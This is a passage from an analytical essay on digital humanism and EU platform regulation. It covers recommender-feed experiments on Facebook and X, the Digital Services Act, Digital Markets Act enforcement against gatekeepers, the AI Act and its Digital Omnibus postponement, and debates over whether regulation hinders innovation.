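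The results probably differ from those on Facebook because the studies demoted different posts. Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, while Piccardi and colleagues demoted only hostile posts. How people write about the other side seems to matter more than which side they belong to. Werthner's worry about an emotional Web therefore has better support than the manifesto's worry about echo chambers.

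His claim that negative emotion earns clicks received less support. Users who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but they did not use X measurably less. Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. These results don't refute him, because X's algorithm had already selected the posts, and a moderate post may need to be unusually interesting to be selected. Larooij and Törnberg also cite earlier research in which negative and moral-emotional language was more likely to go viral.

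The best evidence that users adapt to recommendations comes from an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and the rest had not, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and off separately.

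Turning on the algorithmic feed moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party. According to the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues shift faster than deeper political identities.

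The people who turned the algorithm on also began following more conservative activists. Even in chronological order, their feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The recommendation had become part of their record of choices, as Anna's click on the column had. This would explain why turning the algorithm off changed so little, and perhaps why the Facebook experiments found no effect on attitudes.

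The result calls for caution, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from those who kept the default, and X's ownership and politics in 2023 set it apart from other platforms. But the result undermines the most common argument against Werthner, that if switching an algorithm off changes nothing, the algorithm never had an influence.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

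The DSA lets companies choose how they rank content but requires them to explain the ranking. All but the smallest platforms must state which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why, and any options users have for changing those criteria. If Anna's news site were a platform under the law, it would have to disclose that it ranks articles by what similar readers clicked on.

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that works without profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Each year they must assess the risks their systems pose to elections and public debate, among other things, and reduce the risks they find. They must give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

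The experiments suggest that the option without profiling may not achieve much by itself. Turning off X's algorithm did not change opinions, and Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content. The option might help more if it were on from the day people signed up, before recommendations had shaped whom they follow, but the DSA does not make it the default. A company could meet the duty to reduce risks by demoting hostile posts, as Piccardi and colleagues did. That could achieve more than the option without profiling, but someone would have to decide which political posts count as hostile.

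In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram make a lasting choice between the profiled feed and one without profiling. Both platforms had kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other.

The Commission has moved more slowly on the ranking systems themselves. In June 2025 it made binding a set of commitments by the shopping platform AliExpress, including more transparency about recommendations. Its first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros against X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X's recommender to cover the platform's switch to a system based on its chatbot, Grok. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's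 design is addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommender.

Access to data may matter most in the long run, because much of the dispute over the Facebook study concerned changes that outsiders could not see. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register major changes to their algorithms, and that Meta had not updated the dataset they used since 2022. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. Rules that took effect the same month let approved researchers apply for internal data as well.

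That right covers research on risks in the EU, where evidence is badly needed because all the experiments above studied Americans in a two-party system. But it entitles researchers only to data. To run experiments that change what people see, they still need the company's cooperation or a workaround such as a browser extension.

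## What regulators are asked to do, and the dispute over EU law

Digital humanists agree that someone must act against the large platforms, but they word the demand differently. In the 2019 manifesto, which TU Wien publishes, regulators "need to intervene with tech monopolies". In Werthner's 2024 textbook chapter, which restates the principles, they must intervene "to break up technology monopolies". EUDHIT, an EU project linked to the movement, has rewritten the manifesto in plain language. The heading in the English version on TU Wien's site is "Break up unhealthy tech monopolies", while the German version, *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus*, has "begrenzen" ("limit"). Below these headings, the demand in both versions is only that regulators be ready to act against such monopolies.

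The manifesto's signatories endorsed the vaguest of these wordings, since an authority intervenes whether it fines a company, imposes rules on it or makes it sell a business. Limiting a monopoly leaves the company whole but restricts what it may do. A break-up forces a sale, and its effect depends on where the company is divided. Splitting a single messaging service would cut its users off from one another, but separating Instagram from Facebook would leave both networks intact. Werthner's wording covers both cases, although his account of network effects is an argument against dividing a network.

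### Rules set in advance

The EU chose limits, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Markets Act*, points out that the DMA's rules apply in advance. In an ordinary competition case, the authority must define a market, prove that the company dominates it and prove that its conduct did harm. The DMA replaces most of that work with numbers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

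- It had a turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least 75 billion euros in the last one, and it offers the same core service in at least three member states.
- That service, such as a search engine, an app store or a social network, has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

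A company can contest the presumption, and after a market investigation the Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper that does not meet the thresholds. In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft (European Parliament, 2026). It added Booking, which dominates the market Tiscover once served, in May 2024.

Several of the duties address problems Werthner describes. Booking may no longer forbid hotels from offering a lower price on their own websites. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above those of competitors, or combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. Apple and Google must let people install apps from other stores. WhatsApp must let users of competing services message its own users if those services request a connection. This is the remedy that let the better newcomer win in the messaging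 example. Two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, were the first to connect to WhatsApp, in November 2025. Gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, but the DMA gives it no power to block them.

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach. It can force a sale only if it has found at least three breaches within eight years, the company has kept or strengthened its position, and the measure is proportionate. The Commission has not yet used this power. So the DMA allows the break-up that Werthner asks for, but only as a last resort.

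### What the Commission has done with it

In March 2025 the Commission told Apple in detail how to make iPhones work with other companies' devices. The first fines followed in April, as European Interest's *Chair Anna Cavazzini reacts to first Commission decision* reports. The Commission fined Apple 500 million euros for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta 200 million euros for making users choose between paying and agreeing to the full use of their data.

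Apple has also challenged its designation as a gatekeeper. It argued that its app stores for different devices were separate services, which matters because each service has to reach the thresholds by itself. According to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026), the EU's General Court rejected this argument in July 2026 because all the stores connect developers with users.

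On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google a total of 890 million euros. Its decision on search, *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026), found that Google ranks its own shopping, flight, train and lodging services above those of competitors. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine for search at 460 million euros, or 0.13% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet takes in that much in about eleven hours, and the maximum fine would have been about 77 times as large.

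The case suggests that rules set in advance are faster. The Commission opened an investigation of Google's shopping results under ordinary competition law in 2010 and reached a decision in 2017, and Google's last appeal failed in 2024. Under the DMA, the Commission took 28 months to reach a decision on much the same conduct. But the 2017 fine was 2.42 billion euros, more than five times the DMA fine, and Google was still favouring its own services nine years later.

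According to Agence Europe's *Direct competitors of digital giants criticise European Commission’s poor implementation of DMA*, competitors consider the fines too low to deter anyone, while gatekeepers want the Commission to base them only on revenue earned in the EU. Digital Watch's *European Union reviews platform power in third annual Digital Markets Act report* summarises the Commission's own first review, which found more choice of app stores, browsers and search engines but continuing problems with enforcement. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more critical, concluding in *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) that the gatekeepers still probably break the law "far too often" for consumers to have a real choice.

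The Commission now wants to extend the DMA to cloud computing, the rental of computing power and storage. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure are gatekeepers, although neither reaches the thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) reported in early October that a decision was in draft. This is the closest the DMA has come to addressing Werthner's point about AI, since AI developers without their own data centres have to rent computing power from companies like these.

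### Why the AI Act leaves market power alone

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which companies can adapt to many tasks. Since August 2025, anyone who releases a new one in the EU has had to document how it works and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements.

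Makers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which only well-funded developers can afford. The makers must test these models for dangerous abilities, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

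The AI Act treats AI as a product that must be safe, so a company's duties depend on its models and not on its market share. The Act gives competitors no access to computing power or data, and it doesn't cover mergers. Werthner complains that ChatGPT privatised public writing. The published summary can show people roughly what a model was trained on, but it doesn't entitle them to any of the proceeds. Compliance also takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's.

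The DMA could do more about concentration in AI. Open Future's *Our submission to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (2025) argues that the DMA already applies when a gatekeeper builds AI into a service such as search, and that the EU should extend it. Enforcement is behind even where the submission says the DMA already applies, since the search decision of July 2026 did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google puts above its results.

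### The letter and the petition

Werthner has cited these laws as signs of growing awareness, and the evidence supports no stronger link between them and his movement. The special advisers Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer gave the Commission their joint report on competition policy for the digital era in April 2019, the same month as the Vienna workshop. The advisers and the workshop participants were reacting to the same companies. The Commission has since come to describe the internet's history much as Werthner does. Its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes an internet that "appeared as a free space for the many" and "is now dominated by the few".

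The movement did try to defend the laws once they were in force. In February 2025 the Digital Humanism Initiative started *An Open Letter on the Urgent Need to Regulate Digital Technologies* (2025), which Werthner and some 400 others signed. They asked the EU to enforce the DSA and the DMA fully and to complete the AI Act on schedule in 2026. They also asked it to adopt the proposals for integration and investment in two reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Draghi's views partly conflicted with theirs, because in his report he also blames EU rules for holding back technology companies, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in part of the AI Act.

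The letter became Petition 0710/2025 to the European Parliament. Erich Prem, president of the Association of Digital Humanism, presented it to the Petitions Committee on 16 July 2025. All political groups there supported the petition, and the committee forwarded it to the trade and internal market committees, according to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Written response to our petition by the European Commission*.

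In its reply of 8 September, included in the European Parliament's *Notice to Members* (2025), the Commission called the DMA "an enabler rather than a hindrance for innovation" and assured the petitioners that enforcement was independent of trade talks with the United States. It had given the digital rights group EDRi the same assurance in August, in *Response to concern over US influence on DMA enforcement* (2025). It also told the petitioners that its commitment to the goals of the AI Act "remains unchanged".

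Ten weeks later, the Commission proposed to postpone much of the AI Act. Because the Petitions Committee had decided to keep the petition open, the Initiative had hoped to use it in exactly this situation. The committee was sympathetic, but it can only ask questions and refer matters to others, and the petition did not change the outcome. In March 2026 Parliament approved its own position on the postponement by 569 votes to 45, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026).

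### Censorship, discrimination and the Brussels effect

In September 2025, the Digital Humanism Initiative responded to American pressure on the EU with a statement, *In Defense of Dignity and Independence*. It rejects the charge that EU rules restrict free speech and fair competition, and argues that the real reason for the pressure is that the rules restrict the power of American companies. It also points to the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. This can happen because other countries copy the rules or because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere.

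Some of the Initiative's examples of copying had not become law. South Korea passed an AI law, but Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025. The open letter mentions Brazil's "adoption" of an AI law, but only the Senate had passed it at the time.

The Brussels effect is also the best argument for the American charge of censorship. In July 2025 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued that companies tend to keep one set of content rules worldwide, so the DSA affects what Americans can post and read. The Commission replied to the petitioners that national and other EU laws define what is illegal, not the DSA. That is true, but the DSA also requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to public debate. Lawful posts can create such risks, so a cautious company may demote more posts than it needs to. The charge is much weaker against the DMA, which has almost nothing to do with what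 people post.

As for discrimination, six of the seven gatekeepers have American parent companies and the seventh, ByteDance, is Chinese. The usual defence is that the thresholds are the same for everyone and that Europe has no platform large enough to reach them. That defence will be harder to make if the Commission designates AWS and Azure, two American services below the thresholds. The Initiative itself accepts that the rules restrict the American giants. A rule can affect mostly foreign companies without being unfair, but the Commission has to show that it would treat an equally important European company the same way.

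American threats have not stopped enforcement. The Commission fined Google while new US tariffs were looming, according to the headline of Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reports that regulators praised Google's progress and that further fines were unlikely. Outsiders can't tell whether the threats made the fine smaller.

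### Does regulation hinder innovation?

Opponents of the DMA can point to products that Europeans got late or not at all. Meta launched its network Threads in the EU five months later than in the United States, and Apple has held back iPhone features that it says the DMA would force it to open to competitors. The full title of Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) sums up the complaint as "fines, delayed features and unclear benefits". Gatekeepers also told the Commission that the rules make their services worse to use, according to The Brussels Times' *EU executive's review of Digital Markets Act draws over 450 public responses*.

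Google's compliance with the DMA, an example from Werthner's own field, should trouble him more. To comply, Google gave comparison sites more room in its results and removed some features that led directly to hotels. Google reported in 2024 that free clicks to the websites of hotels and other businesses had fallen by up to 30%. Google has an interest in reporting a large drop, but a rule against one gatekeeper could plausibly send travellers to another, Booking, and leave the hotel paying commission.

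European start-ups complain about the cost of regulation. The European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, argues in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) that overlapping duties and duplicate paperwork raise costs and slow innovation, but it gives no measurements. The Initiative's statement calls the claim that regulation hinders innovation "demonstrably false", but also cites no study. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* quotes 43 associations, who more cautiously say they see no "credible evidence" that deregulation is necessary or effective.

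An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied to nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data since 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have depended on the data that the law was meant to protect, but the study is enough to show that "demonstrably false" is wrong as a general statement.

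The GDPR also seems to have helped the largest companies at first. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the law took effect. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained in relative terms. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants both strict rules for everyone and weaker monopolies, but less of one for the DMA, whose duties fall only on gatekeepers.

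Intervention against a monopoly can also increase innovation. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly Bell had to license its patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Martin Watzinger and colleagues, 2020) found that other companies then built more on Bell's inventions, except in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut competitors out. The government broke up the Bell System in 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, 2022) found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19%, driven by companies outside the former monopoly.

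Bell's history suggests that the difference between "limit" and "break up" can matter a lot. Access to Bell's technology did little for competitors while Bell still controlled the market they needed to enter. But a telephone monopoly with local wires is very different from a search engine, and patents are a rough measure of innovation. Both studies support Werthner's demand more than they support a general claim that regulation is harmless.

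Some critics think EU regulation does too little. The accountants' federation EFAA told the Commission that gatekeepers remain structurally dominant despite the DMA, and that the EU should address concentration more directly. Werthner's diagnosis leads to a similar objection, because he traces the Web's troubles to advertising that rewards clicks, and the EU's laws allow such advertising. After its fine, Meta agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026, but it still earns money from the attention of people who choose that version.

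### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its stated reasons for amending the AI Act were to solve problems of implementation and lighten the burden on companies (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets welfare benefits. The Commission's best reason was that these rules were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. The start-ups of the European AI Forum welcomed a delay for this reason.

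The Digital Humanism Initiative had warned of the plan six days earlier in *Good News and Alarming News*. After the proposal came out, the Initiative published *Digital Omnibus Threatens EU Regulation*, which attacks the "false myth" that regulation is the main obstacle to innovation. This position is stronger than the one in its September statement, because a law can have costs without being the main obstacle. But the statement doesn't address the separate problem of late standards.

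Negotiators agreed on the final text for AI on 7 May 2026, and Parliament adopted it in June. The text postpones the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. It adds a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The duties for general-purpose models are largely unchanged.

For digital humanists, the loss therefore concerns the manifesto's demand that humans make the decisions affecting rights more than its demand about monopolies. A job applicant rejected by software in 2027 will have to wait for protection originally due in 2026. Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), a joint appeal with other groups, warned that the text weakens the AI Act and encourages industry to lobby for further weakening.

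The other side was not satisfied either. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), had asked lawmakers to postpone the rules quickly and then review the law's structure. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a critic of overregulation calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. If the standards are late again, the same dispute will return in 2027.

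### Werthner's doubt about law

Even before the DMA was in force, Werthner doubted that legislation would be enough. In his 2022 essay *Geopolitics, Digital Sovereignty…What's in a Word?*, he writes that the EU has its legal framework, which is "not trivial", and asks whether that gives it the capacity to compete. He mentions the indecision over Gaia-X, a European project for shared data infrastructure, and the plans to subsidise an American company to make chips in Europe. Later events support his doubt about subsidies. Germany promised Intel almost ten billion euros for a factory in Magdeburg, which Intel cancelled in 2025.

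Another of Werthner's examples, the planned sale of the British chip designer Arm to Nvidia, now counts against him because the companies gave up the deal in February 2022 after regulators in the United States, Britain and the EU objected.

He also objects to the term "digital sovereignty". He follows the historian F. H. Hinsley in defining sovereignty as final and absolute authority, which cannot be divided. The EU shares its powers with its member states, which often act independently. Fifteen of them, he notes, had signed up to China's Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure investment. The joint open letter he signed three years later nevertheless calls for "digital sovereignty".

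Werthner prefers the term "strategic autonomy", and traces "autonomy" to the Greek for making one's own laws. Europe would have to set its own rules in key sectors and decide what to leave to others. He insists that this is not protectionism, because foreign companies would be welcome if they followed the rules. In foreign policy he wants a "digital non-aligned" Europe that can work with both the United States and China without belonging to either camp.

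This is more realistic than trying to replace every American service, but Werthner skips the hardest step, which is deciding what not to do. He calls it "often the forgotten part", then lists European strengths from aeronautics to banking without choosing among them. He also welcomes foreign companies on conditions that he assumes Europe can enforce. In cloud computing, where AWS and Azure are the two largest providers in the EU, the Commission can set rules for them, but it can't credibly threaten to exclude them while European companies and public services have no alternative.
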